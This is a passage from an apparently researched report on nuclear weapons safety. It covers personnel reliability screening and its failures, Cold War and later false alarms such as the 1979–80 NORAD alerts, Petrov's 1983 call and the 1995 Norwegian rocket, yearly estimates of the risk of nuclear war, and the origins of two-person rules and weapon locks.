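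Commanders also kept quiet about problems in their units. In 1969 an Air Force major admitted letting three guards stay on nuclear duty after learning of their dangerous psychiatric problems, because he was short of men. In the early 1980s an Army company commander at a nuclear missile site ignored a subordinate's request for drug testing for three months, knowing he was unlikely to get replacements. In another Army missile battalion, 23 people whom drug dealers had named as customers stayed in the program because there was no hard evidence against them. The program also failed to detect John Walker, a certified Navy communications specialist who sold secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968 until his arrest in 1985.

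Abrams wanted a medical examination of every candidate, standard psychological tests, and regular reviews by outside psychiatrists. The Pentagon took up some related ideas. According to GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), it was then revising its rules on training, screening criteria, reporting by colleagues and repeat investigations, and the current manual requires a new investigation every five years. But medical staff can still clear a candidate from records alone if they are complete, and the manual does not include a psychological test in normal screening.

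It is unclear how much an initial test would help. Two researchers who studied Navy cases in 1963 found that the most dangerous situations involved men who showed no psychiatric symptoms when first assigned. Watching people over time should catch more of those cases, but it relies on colleagues speaking up, and those at Bangor stayed silent.

### Boredom, fatigue and habit

Screening also addresses the wrong problem if the job itself makes reliable people unreliable. In the 1980s a missile launch officer could spend up to a year of a four-year tour underground, mostly waiting. Submarine crews worked an 18-hour cycle of six hours on and twelve off, which the body clock cannot adjust to, and often suffered from insomnia and poor coordination. The Navy began moving its submarines to a 24-hour day in the mid-2010s.

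The best direct evidence of harm comes from comparing submarine crews with sailors on surface ships who had passed the same health screening. Between 1968 and 1973, the submariners had twice the rate of neuropsychiatric illness. Most other evidence comes from laboratories and civilian work. For example, pilots in flight simulators make the most errors between three and five in the morning. Performance tends to be best under moderate stress and worst when a task is very dull or very frightening, and a launch crew may go from one extreme to the other in a minute.

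*Why Mistakes Happen Even When the Stakes Are High* (Dumas, 2001) gives examples of what people do to escape boredom. Guards at an Army depot in Utah that held nerve gas raced their vehicles and played marathon card games. A helmsman on an American aircraft carrier said he took LSD almost every day on duty because he could not otherwise get through eight hours at the wheel. These are individual stories, and the helmsman's rests on his word alone. The Air Force found milder lapses in its missile bunkers, and in 2013 it punished launch officers for leaving a blast door open while a crewmate slept.

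Dumas, an economist at the University of Texas at Dallas, thought habit could be as dangerous as boredom. During an exercise over West Germany in the 1980s, a British pilot followed his usual training routine, forgot that his missiles were live, and shot down a friendly aircraft. No personnel screening would have identified him as a risk, because he was not drunk, ill or disloyal.

### Minot to Barksdale, 2007

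A similar mistake happened with nuclear warheads on 29 and 30 August 2007. Crews at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale in Louisiana for disposal, and should have fitted them all with dummy warheads, but six still had real ones. The storage crew, the crew that moved the missiles and the crew that loaded them onto a B-52 bomber all failed to make the required checks. The bomber's navigator inspected only the missiles under one wing, which had dummy warheads. The bomber stood overnight at Minot without the special guard that nuclear weapons require, flew to Barksdale, and sat there for hours before someone noticed the six warheads, which had been missing for about 36 hours without anyone knowing.

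At least four groups could have caught the error, but all of them had handled the same kind of missile many times and expected to see dummy warheads, so their failures were dependent. The warheads were not armed, so the danger was theft or a crash rather than a nuclear explosion.

The Air Force dismissed several commanders and withdrew certification from about 65 airmen. Counting all of these airmen as individually unreliable would also be misleading, because investigators found that the base had drifted away from its own procedures. The current Air Force manual describes decertification as "neither a punitive measure nor the basis for disciplinary action", though the airmen at Minot probably did not see it that way.

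### Cheating and drugs in the missile force

In January 2014 the Air Force secretary, Deborah Lee James, announced that 34 launch officers were implicated in cheating on proficiency tests, according to Engineering Evil's *37 US nuclear missile launch officers involved in drug, cheating scandal* (2014), a repost of a news story. Three other launch officers were among eleven Air Force officers in a drug investigation. The cheating was at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which operates a third of US land-based missiles. The number of officers under suspicion later rose to about a hundred, including some who had known about the cheating and said nothing. The wing commander resigned and nine other officers lost their commands.

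Officers needed 90% to pass the monthly test, but commanders used perfect scores to decide promotions, and James blamed the cheating on the resulting climate of stress and fear. For years, then, the records had shown a force with near-perfect knowledge, when some of the answers had been copied. Sharing answers also weakens the check that two officers provide in a launch bunker, because officers who copied from the same source are likely to have the same gaps in knowledge and so be unable to correct each other.

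In 2016, drug cases came to light among young airmen who guarded the missile fields at F. E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming. The Air Force disciplined fourteen of them, and courts martial convicted six of using or distributing LSD, according to court records that the Associated Press obtained. Prosecutors did not accuse any of them of taking it on duty. The armed forces had dropped LSD from their standard urine test in 2006 because so few samples tested positive.

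Dumas had pointed to this weakness fifteen years earlier. There was no inexpensive mass test for LSD, and he suspected that a crackdown on drugs that showed up in urine might be pushing some people towards it. The success of drug testing in the 1980s may therefore have been partly in catching marijuana users. LSD is also among the drugs that the program treats most severely, because it can cause flashbacks.

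### The 2014 reviews and the record since

In 2013 the deputy commander of STRATCOM lost his post during an inquiry into counterfeit poker chips, and the general in charge of the land-based missiles lost his after heavy drinking on an official visit to Moscow. After these cases and the one at Malmstrom, the defence secretary ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. GAO reports that the reviews found problems with leadership, morale and investment, and that many senior leaders did not know what their own units had already reported in self-assessments.

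The reviews concluded that the reliability program had become too complicated. Intrusive inspections had led units to concentrate on paperwork for the next inspection rather than on whether people were reliable. The Pentagon cut the standard to nine essential elements and dropped a rule that commanders must temporarily decertify someone as soon as they heard of a possible reason for removal. The Air Force moved its guards to a separate standard, Arming and Use of Force. It also set up a central office to screen newcomers, because commanders outside the nuclear forces had been applying the rules too strictly or too loosely.

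These changes involve an always/never trade-off. Commanders who no longer have to suspend people over every doubt can keep more trained people at work, but some of those people will be on duty while doubts about them are unresolved. Officials expected to need about 15 years to carry out most of the recommendations and measure whether they had worked. In 2021 GAO found that a key measure of progress on the guards used unreliable data.

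At the end of 2016, the Personnel Reliability Program covered 10,603 people, and another 36,464 Air Force guards met a separate standard. The second figure includes guards at bases without nuclear weapons, so the combined total cannot be compared with the 66,510 people the program covered in 1990. The services must still send the Pentagon their removal figures every February. The guards' standard now applies the same essential elements as the program, and the 2024 manual requires guards to take the same yearly drug test as people in the program.

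Stassis (2025), in *Security squadron commander relieved of duty after airmen fatalities*, reported that the commander of a security squadron at F. E. Warren had asked to be relieved after the deaths of airmen, saying he was unable to carry out his duties. Everyone in the program is expected to do the same. In March 2026, during American and Israeli strikes on Iran, the 5th Space Warning Squadron, a missile-warning unit, banned all its personnel from drinking alcohol, according to Stassis (2026), in *Space Force squadron barred from alcohol amid US-Israeli strikes on Iran*.

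The rules may not get stricter in a crisis. The directive that Abrams examined called the program "a peacetime program" and acknowledged that following it in wartime might be impractical, so unscreened people could end up handling weapons when mistakes would matter most.

### Russia, Britain and Pakistan

Outsiders know much less about other nuclear forces. In 1991 Abrams found no published Soviet guidelines or removal figures, but he thought screening similar to the American kind was probably in place. Recruits for the missile forces needed a sound political record, and Russians filled most of the sensitive posts, though they were barely half of the population. In the 1990s and 2000s the United States helped Russia improve its screening by supplying polygraphs and drug-testing equipment to the directorate that looks after the warheads.

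Working conditions may have been a bigger problem than screening. In *Human to Err*, Vigre Lundius describes a 1999 visit to Russia's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in Moscow, where staff at the monitors and telephones worked 24 hours without sleep. Lundius, a physician who dealt with shift work, knew that the accident rate triples by the end of a 16-hour shift. In the same booklet, a retired Soviet admiral recalls staying awake for days on his submarine's bridge with coffee and vodka. He was sometimes too tired to tell the green lights from the red on the instrument panel, while he and his crew could launch more than a hundred warheads. He was one witness speaking to an anti-nuclear audience, but his account is easier to believe because it reflects badly on him.

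According to Abrams, Britain did no special screening of its nuclear personnel in 1991 beyond the normal checks on fitness for military service. France gave its nuclear personnel a written psychological test and re-examined them twice a year. British forces now test for drugs, and in 2017 the Royal Navy dismissed nine sailors from HMS *Vigilant*, a submarine that carries Trident missiles, after they tested positive for cocaine. Fatigue is also a growing concern, because some recent British patrols have lasted more than six months, at least twice as long as the patrols that worried American researchers in the 1960s.

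Pakistan built a reliability programme on the American model after 2001, under the Strategic Plans Division, the military body that manages its arsenal. Shaun Gregory, a British security scholar, wrote in 2009 that several intelligence agencies vetted candidates for up to a year. He also reported that the army chose officers for nuclear duty almost entirely from Punjab, because it thought them less likely to have links with religious extremists. Like the Soviet preference for Russians, this practice uses people's origins in place of evidence about them as individuals. In 2011 a police bodyguard from Punjab murdered the province's governor, Salman Taseer, over his criticism of the blasphemy law. The guard had no connection with nuclear weapons, but Pakistani newspapers reported that he had been able to join the governor's escort even though police had earlier marked him as a security risk.

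## Records of false alarms and mistaken launches

Carefully screening crews cannot prevent a warning system from showing missiles that do not exist. American and Soviet systems did so several times during the Cold War. A research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995, and in 2022 an Indian unit fired a missile into Pakistan by mistake. No known false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, though some went far enough up the chain of command that officials counted the minutes left to respond.

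### How an American warning reached the president

The fullest public account of the American warning system is *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, October 1980). The Senate armed services committee had asked Hart and Goldwater, two of its members, to investigate after a run of false alarms. Their report explained that NORAD's computers analysed satellite and radar data and sent the results to the Pentagon war room, its backup in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the forerunner of STRATCOM. The satellites and one type of radar also sent their data directly to NORAD and these three command posts, so officers could compare the two versions. If something looked suspicious, they discussed it in up to three stages of conference call.

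| Conference | Who joined | Number, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Missile display | Duty officers at the command posts | 3,703 routine, 147 for possible threats |
| Threat assessment | Senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | 4 |
| Missile attack | All senior officials, including the president | None, then or earlier |

About one possible threat in 37 went beyond the duty officers. The only missile attack conference President Carter had joined was an exercise in October 1977. He may have ordered a simulated retaliatory launch during it, according to the National Security Archive (2024), a research institute that publishes declassified documents.

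One of the four threat assessment conferences took place at four in the morning on 3 October 1979, and the Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told Brzezinski that a radar on the west coast had indicated "with high confidence" a submarine missile that would land off Oregon. (The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) Under the rules, the Pentagon duty officer should have called in Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer held off because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted moment of impact was passing. Odom found it chilling to wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. He could have connected Carter instantly, but the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

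Hart and Goldwater blamed the alarm on a rocket body falling out of orbit. Two days after the alarm, Odom (1979) had written in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* that investigators thought this explanation less and less probable, and that the software should have been able to tell a falling object from a missile.

The March 1980 alarm followed an actual launch of four missiles, which Soviet submarines fired in a training exercise near the Kuril Islands. American computers projected that one might reach Alaska, Canada or Oregon. Odom (1980), in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, reported that the threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, when it was clear the missiles had come down in Kamchatka. By then SAC had changed its readiness, and the president's airborne command post had begun to roll.

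### The test data of November 1979

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD falsely showed a mass Soviet attack, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the episode to President Carter in a memorandum reproduced in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979). Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed that the picture made no sense, because the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. They concluded in under six minutes that the attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes as the time until NORAD was confident that no attack was under way.

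Newspapers reported that NORAD's false alarm of November 1979 happened because somebody had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, and this is still the usual explanation. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls it a distortion. Staff were testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulation moved onto the live display in a way that nobody could explain. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. People contributed to the error by running the test on a computer connected to the live system. Defense Secretary Harold Brown then prohibited such tests unless everyone concerned had advance warning.

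Ten fighters took off, as did the airborne command post, without the president aboard. Accounts conflict on whether nuclear forces went on higher alert. *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*, a 2015 fact sheet from the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, describes missile crews going to their highest alert and bombers preparing for take-off. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also describes a full alert. However, Brown told Carter that nobody had ordered any increase in the alert of any nuclear force. Brown had the best access to the facts, but he also had a reason to reassure the president.

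It is also unclear how close the alarm came to reaching Carter. Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary, wrote in his 1996 memoirs that Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, believing that everyone would be dead in half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

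The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates this call to the November alarm, whereas Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. June seems more likely, because the November alarm came in mid-morning, Washington time, and the June one began at 2.26 a.m. The figure of 2,200 also fits the June fault, which turned zeros into twos. But the figure of 250 does not, and Gates mentioned exercise tapes, which belong to November. He was repeating what Brzezinski had told him and may have merged the two alarms.

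### The computer chip of June 1980

On 3 June 1980 the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of missiles. SAC's display cleared, then showed incoming land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screens showed submarine-launched ones.

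Within minutes, officers at all the command posts had decided the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not build up as they would in a real attack, and each post was seeing something different. The Pacific Command's airborne command post still took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was following the checklist for a threat assessment conference.

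NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message to show that its lines were open. The message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the number of missiles. A faulty 46-cent chip in the communications equipment randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. NORAD's staff could not see what their own equipment was sending.

On 6 June engineers ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault, and the false alarm recurred. SAC crews started their engines a second time. According to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officers did not escalate this alarm to a threat assessment conference. Brown told Carter the next day that NORAD could not make the chip fail again in tests, but contractors later concluded that it was the cause.

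### Petrov's judgement in September 1983

Early on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite signalled that the United States had launched five land-based missiles. Sunlight reflected from the tops of clouds had triggered the signal. The equipment appeared to be working properly, so procedure required him to report an attack, but he told his superiors that the alarm was false before he could confirm this.

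According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the alarm because he thought five missiles too few for a real attack and distrusted the satellites. Ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles some minutes later, also showed nothing. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that the satellite system had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready, and that Petrov spent most of his time adjusting its software. This experience probably helped him, as an officer who knew the system less well might have trusted it more.

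*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) notes that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff, so Petrov was not the only person who could have doubted it. Nothing public suggests that the alarm reached Yuri Andropov, who was then gravely ill. Popular accounts that credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war assume that a launch would have followed if he had reported an attack.

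The danger also depended on Soviet plans, and the evidence about them conflicts. On one view, the Soviet Union prepared mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, so its leaders could have waited to see whether anything landed. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and later Russian strategy as the warning systems improved. The National Security Archive (2019) considers Soviet strategy largely undocumented, but thinks Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia now has a launch-on-warning policy.

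### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

The publicly known false alarm that came closest to a leader occurred in Russia on 25 January 1995. Norwegian and American scientists had launched a large rocket from an island off Norway to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators saw it fly like a missile from an American submarine, and a single missile could have been the start of a larger attack. Norway had told Russia about the launch in advance, but the notice never reached the radar crews.

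Boris Yeltsin said the launch had prompted him to activate the briefcase that connects the Russian president to the nuclear command system. Russian satellites watching the American missile fields detected no other launches. Blair, Harold Feiveson and Frank von Hippel wrote in 1997 that officers needed about eight minutes to determine that the rocket was heading out to sea, a few minutes short of the deadline for responding to an attack.

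Some specialists think the danger has been exaggerated. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian arms control negotiator, argued in 1997 that the Russian command system had worked as designed. Yeltsin announced the episode himself the day after it happened, when his war in Chechnya was going badly and he had reason to want to look in control. It remains the only publicly known case in which a false warning led a president to activate his nuclear briefcase.

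### India's missile in March 2022

On 9 March 2022 an Indian air force unit accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile, without a warhead, during what the government later called routine maintenance. According to Pakistan's military, the missile flew 124 kilometres into Pakistani territory in under four minutes and came down near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but hurt nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later.

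The Indian government first blamed the launch on a technical malfunction. An inquiry then found that officers had departed from standard procedures, and the government dismissed three of them in August 2022. The air force later told a court in Delhi that the crew had left the missile's combat connectors plugged in.

Nobody stopped India's mistaken launch of a BrahMos missile, because the missile cannot be recalled and its flight lasted only about seven minutes. The launch ended without harm because the missile carried no warhead and Pakistan did not retaliate. Bloomberg reported that Pakistan had prepared to fire a similar missile back, but held off because something about the launch looked wrong. Pakistan complained that India had not used the military hotline between the two countries. There is no public evidence that either prime minister had to make a decision before the missile landed.

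In May 2025, during four days of fighting, India deliberately fired missiles of the same type at Pakistani air bases. Rana Sanaullah, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister, said afterwards that the military had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the missile approaching Nur Khan air base carried a nuclear warhead. He had a political interest in making India look reckless, but his figure is plausible for the last stage of a supersonic flight.

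### Who made the errors and who caught them

| Incident | What went wrong | What exposed the error | Time | Highest person known to be involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | A radar mistook some object for a missile | No second radar confirmed it | 4–5 minutes left | Odom |
| November 1979 | Test data appeared on live screens | Satellites and radars showed nothing | 6–8 minutes to resolve | Senior officers, or possibly Brzezinski |
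| June 1980 | A chip corrupted messages | Sensors showed nothing, and the posts' numbers disagreed | Minutes to resolve | Senior officers, and probably Brzezinski |
| September 1983 | A satellite mistook sunlight for launches | Petrov's judgement, then ground radars | About 5 minutes to decide | Soviet general staff |
| January 1995 | A warning notice went astray | The rocket's track, and satellites | About 8 minutes to resolve | Yeltsin |
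| March 2022 | A crew left a missile connected | Nothing, until it landed | About 7 minutes in flight | No leader, as far as is known |

People caused the Norwegian and Indian incidents and contributed to the November 1979 alarm. Equipment caused the alarms of June 1980 and September 1983, although people had designed a dummy message that looked like a real attack in the first case and had put a satellite system into service early in the second. People recognised the mistake in all five false warnings.

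The people who recognised false alarms usually had data from a source that the fault had not affected. The two-sensor rule provides this check, but it depends on the sensors being independent and switched on. Petrov had to judge before radar data could help him, so his case is the strongest evidence both of the value of human judgement and of the system's weakness. War damage to the sensors would also weaken the check. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones struck an early-warning radar at Armavir in southern Russia.

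A record like this is also biased. An uncaught error might have led to war, so a list compiled in peacetime was always going to consist of errors that somebody caught.

### Why launch on warning sets a deadline

Land-based missiles sit in silos whose positions an enemy knows, so many may be destroyed if a president waits until an attack lands. Launch on warning avoids that loss but requires a decision within minutes. Unlike bombers, missiles cannot turn back after a false alarm, and for this reason analysts for the National Security Council doubted in 1960 that the United States would ever fire them on a warning alone.

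A president who is willing to wait for impact does not need to decide whether a warning is true, because a false warning is disproved when nothing lands. A warning was disproved this way on 28 October 1962, in the last hours of the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile would strike near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02 a.m., but the time passed without an explosion. A test tape was simulating a launch from Cuba just as a real satellite came over the horizon, and the operators had confused the two.

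On Blair's timeline for a Russian attack, officers brief the president at about minute nine, and he must choose by minute 17. Officers resolved the alarms of 1979 and 1995 in six to eight minutes, at about the time an American president would be joining the call. An alarm that took 12 minutes to disprove would still have been unresolved while he was deliberating. Missiles from a submarine close to the coast leave no such margin, as Odom discovered. Every minute officers spend checking a warning leaves the president a minute less to think, so an officer who wants to protect the president's time has a reason to wake him before the checks are finished.

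American officials have argued about launching on warning since the 1960s. Robert McNamara, John F. Kennedy's defence secretary, reportedly told a general angrily that the United States would never do so while he held office. Harold Brown thought in 1970 that the possibility of a launch on warning would make an attack on American silos look risky to Moscow. As Carter's defence secretary, he supported adding a version called launch under attack to the war plan. Odom objected in the autumn of 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough", and that American missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty.

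Ronald Reagan's 1981 directive stated that the United States would not irrevocably "rely on" launch on warning, but should leave Soviet planners unsure. George W. Bush criticised the policy as a candidate and Barack Obama did so as president, but neither ended it. The case for keeping it is that an enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike. The reduced risk of deliberate attack would have to outweigh the risk from false alarms, which officials have rarely quantified.

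### Yearly risk estimates

Analysts who quantify the risk of a mistaken launch multiply the frequency of false alarms by the estimated chance that one gets past each remaining check. Hart and Goldwater reported four threat assessment conferences in 18 months, or about 2.7 a year. If one in 100 had reached the president as a believable attack, and one in 100 of those had led him to launch, the risk would have been about 0.03% a year. If the chances were one in 20 and one in ten, it would have been about 1.3%. The fiftyfold difference comes from the assumed probabilities, because only the frequency of conferences was observed.

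In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*, Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler (2013) made a much more careful calculation of how often a war might start because one side mistakes a false alarm for an attack. They used a fault tree, a diagram for working out how often a set of smaller failures would combine to cause a disaster. They treated false alarms as random events with a steady average rate, which they took from the number of conferences the United States held to evaluate possible attack warnings from 1977 to 1983. For quantities nobody can observe, such as the chance that a leader would launch, they used wide ranges of values and ran the model many times.

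The central estimate of the risk that a false alarm would start a war was about 1% a year, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The estimates were lower under the assumption that a false alarm could start a war only during a crisis.

Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer who helped to invent public-key cryptography, estimated the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war in a 2008 paper. He considered only wars that grow out of a crisis like the one over Cuba. He counted three events in 50 years that could have started such a crisis, or 6% a year, and one of them did. He guessed that the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in such a crisis was between 10% and 50%, and gave the same range for the chance of that use growing into full-scale war. Multiplying the 6% rate, the one-in-three chance of a crisis and the two guesses gives 0.02% to 0.5% a year.

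In *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, Hellman (2020) later preferred a simpler method, ruling out annual risks that were too high or too low. (The NRC is the National Research Council, part of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.) A risk of 10% a year is almost surely too high, because it would leave less than one chance in 500 of surviving 60 years. A risk of 0.1% seemed too low to him, because it implied that current policies could continue for about 1,000 years before a full-scale nuclear war. That left 1% to the nearest power of ten, meaning a range of 0.3% to 3%.

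The upper limit on the yearly risk is well founded, but the lower limit is not. The chance of sixty years without nuclear war is 16% at a yearly risk of 3%, 55% at 1%, and 94% at 0.1%, so the record fits 0.1% better than 1%. Hellman rejected 0.1% because he judged the period too dangerous for so low a risk, and most of the roughly 1,000 people he polled informally agreed.

Other estimates come from surveys. In one published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2024, the median nuclear expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045 at 5%. The median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests, put it at 1%. In *The Missiles of 1962*, Katzenstein (2025) quotes the statistician Nate Silver's figure of 0.35% a year for a large-scale nuclear war and finds it "not unreasonably" chosen. That rate would mean about an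 even chance of at least one such war in 200 years.

| Estimate | What it counts | Method | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013 | US-Russian war started by a false alarm | Fault tree | About 1% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale war from a Cuba-type crisis | Chain of probabilities | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Hellman, 2020 | Full-scale war from any cause | Elimination | 1% (0.3% to 3%) |
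| Forecasting Research Institute, 2024 | Over ten million deaths by 2045 | Survey | About 0.25% (experts), 0.05% (superforecasters) |
| Silver | Large-scale nuclear war | Personal judgement | 0.35% |

The estimates are for different events, so the lower ones do not refute the higher ones. But the risk of a nuclear war started by a false alarm cannot exceed the risk of nuclear war from any cause. Anyone who accepts the forecasters' figures must therefore put the risk from false alarms well below Barrett and colleagues' central estimate.

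Two large reviews gave no figure for the risk. *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, published by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in 2021, compared several methods. In its chapter *Historical Case Study*, Bennett listed 13 known close calls of accidental or unauthorised detonation. Bennett doubted that such cases would ever produce a clear point estimate and thought they were more useful for finding out which routes to nuclear use deserved attention. The National Academies' 2023 report on risk analysis for nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, for which Hellman wrote his comments, assessed the methods but made no estimate.

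### Luck or working safeguards

Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in no way" had the United States come close to nuclear war in June 1980. People had correctly judged the machines' information to be false and prevented any irreversible action. Starting the bombers' engines was a prudent way to protect them, and many further steps would have been needed before an attack. Brown drew the same lesson from the November 1979 false alarm, telling Carter that the system corrected errors before they could cascade.

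Scott Sagan thinks this view is too optimistic. According to the National Security Archive's 2012 account, he believes the alarms might have ended differently if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political crisis. Officials blamed a cheap chip or a wrong tape when they should have examined the system's design. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

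Both sides can cite what happened next. After November 1979 Brown separated test computers from the live system, and when false alarms recurred in June 1980, NORAD launched no fighters. But the June alarms had a different cause, so the earlier repair could not have prevented them. After June, NORAD changed the dummy message so that it no longer resembled an attack, gave its staff a display of what they were sending, and had SAC compare the sensors' data with NORAD's before alerting the bombers. In 1981 the GAO report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* still found poor management and inadequate computers. Blair wrote in the early 1990s that warning failures had continued after 1980 without setting off alerts.

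A crisis can cause several failures at once, which makes the coincidence that Sagan feared more likely than it would be if alarms came at random. If serious alarms did come at random, 2.7 times a year, and lasted six minutes each, two would overlap about once in 12,000 years. But when the New Jersey operators mistook a satellite for a missile in October 1962, the office that should have told them about the satellite had been given other work because of the crisis, and the radars that should have checked their reading were not running. Because failures can be dependent in this way, a good record in quiet years is weak evidence of how safe the system is in a crisis.

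Counting near misses cannot settle the argument. Suppose there were n close calls in T years and none led to a detonation. By the rule used earlier, the record is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n per close call. Multiplying that by the yearly number of close calls, n/T, gives 3/T, which does not depend on n. About 75 years without a disaster is therefore compatible with a yearly risk of up to roughly 4%, whether there were Bennett's 13 cases or 130. Knowing how close each case came to disaster would help, but people who lived through the same crisis disagree even about that. Hellman collected their estimates for the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk of nuclear war at one in 100. Kennedy, according to his speechwriter, put the chance of war between one in three and even.

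Katzenstein doubts that probability is the right tool. In his view, the many close calls show that luck has played a major part in nuclear history, and the word "risk" wrongly suggests odds that somebody could calculate, when some possibilities have not occurred to anyone. His objection is a good reason not to treat these estimates as precise, but it does not help a government choose between launch on warning and waiting. Even a crude comparison is useful for that choice. Waiting removes the danger from a false alarm, however many occur each year.

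The false alarms also bear on the "always" half of the always/never dilemma. Hart and Goldwater noticed an air of confusion at the command posts after the officers decided that the June data were false. They asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy able to create false alarms could teach crews to ignore alarms.

### What the records leave out

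NORAD kept no records of false messages from its own computers before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought such messages might occur two or three times a year. An alarm on 28 May 1980 became public only in 2012. After the false alarm of November 1979, officials told *The New York Times* that the warning had not been urgent enough to notify top officials. Leonid Brezhnev seems to have believed this, and complained to Carter that neither the president nor the defence secretary had been told. In *Brezhnev Message on the NORAD Alert*, Odom dismissed the complaint as the start of a propaganda campaign.

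Outsiders know far less about Soviet and Russian alarms than about American ones, and almost nothing about Chinese, Israeli or North Korean ones. Americans learned only forty years later that a Soviet submarine, B-59, had carried a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban crisis. Bennett expects governments to under-report close calls and occasionally to exaggerate them, and treats any public list as a lower bound on their number. Such a list can still overstate the danger, because a leader like Yeltsin may have made an episode sound worse than it was.

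The number of false alarms also depends on the definition used. Bennett counts a false alert if it reached senior leaders or raised the readiness of nuclear forces. The alarm of 6 June 1980 qualifies because SAC crews started their engines, but even a serious fault does not if duty officers quietly corrected it. Earlier cases stayed secret for so long that the absence of a confirmed nuclear false alarm from the public record since 2022 is weak evidence that none has occurred.

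## The working record of two-person rules, dual keys and coded locks

In October 1958 Fred Iklé, a sociologist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the Air Force, finished a classified memorandum on how a careless or mentally disturbed person could set off a nuclear weapon. *On the Risk of an Accidental or Unauthorized Nuclear Detonation* (Iklé, 1958) proposed locks on the weapons themselves and wider use of sensors that keep a warhead inert until it has gone through a real launch. Iklé worked on it with Gerald Aronson, a psychiatrist, and Albert Madansky, a statistician. Madansky argued that the absence of past accidents did not mean the chance of one was zero.

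Iklé (2005), in *We Were Lucky After Hiroshima*, recalled that American weapons had no locks until 1957, and that a single airman with access to one could have caused a detonation. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) reports that by January 1958 the Air Force's weapon safety group was including a standard paragraph on this risk in its studies. The group wrote that a knowledgeable person with time and intent could detonate any warhead it had examined, so guards were the main protection. Stevens worked on weapon safety for three decades at Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons.

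Iklé also remembered that General Curtis LeMay had ordered the Air Force to carry out all of Iklé's recommendations. This fits the history of two-person control better than the history of locks. In 1959 Strategic Air Command (SAC) fitted its bombers with a second switch, so that another crew member had to confirm the intention to drop a bomb, though Stevens credits a Sandia study for that change. Stevens also credits Iklé with helping to bring about formal screening of people in sensitive jobs, and perhaps with being the first to think of a lock sealed inside the warhead. But it was 1977 before the crews of American land-based missiles needed an unlock code that they did not already have.

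### How each safeguard works

The two-person rule relies on each person being able to recognise a wrong act by the other and stop or report it. In a Minuteman launch centre, the two key switches are too far apart for one officer to turn both. The keys and the sealed authentication cards are kept in a safe with two padlocks, and each officer knows the combination to only one. A launch also needs the vote of a second crew, which is in another bunker miles away and checks the order for itself. The rule also applies to guards. An older edition of the U.S. Air Force safety rules required a two-person team to watch a silo continuously in certain conditions if it held a warhead or launch codes.

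The sealed cards do a different job from the keys, which is to expose a forged or garbled order.

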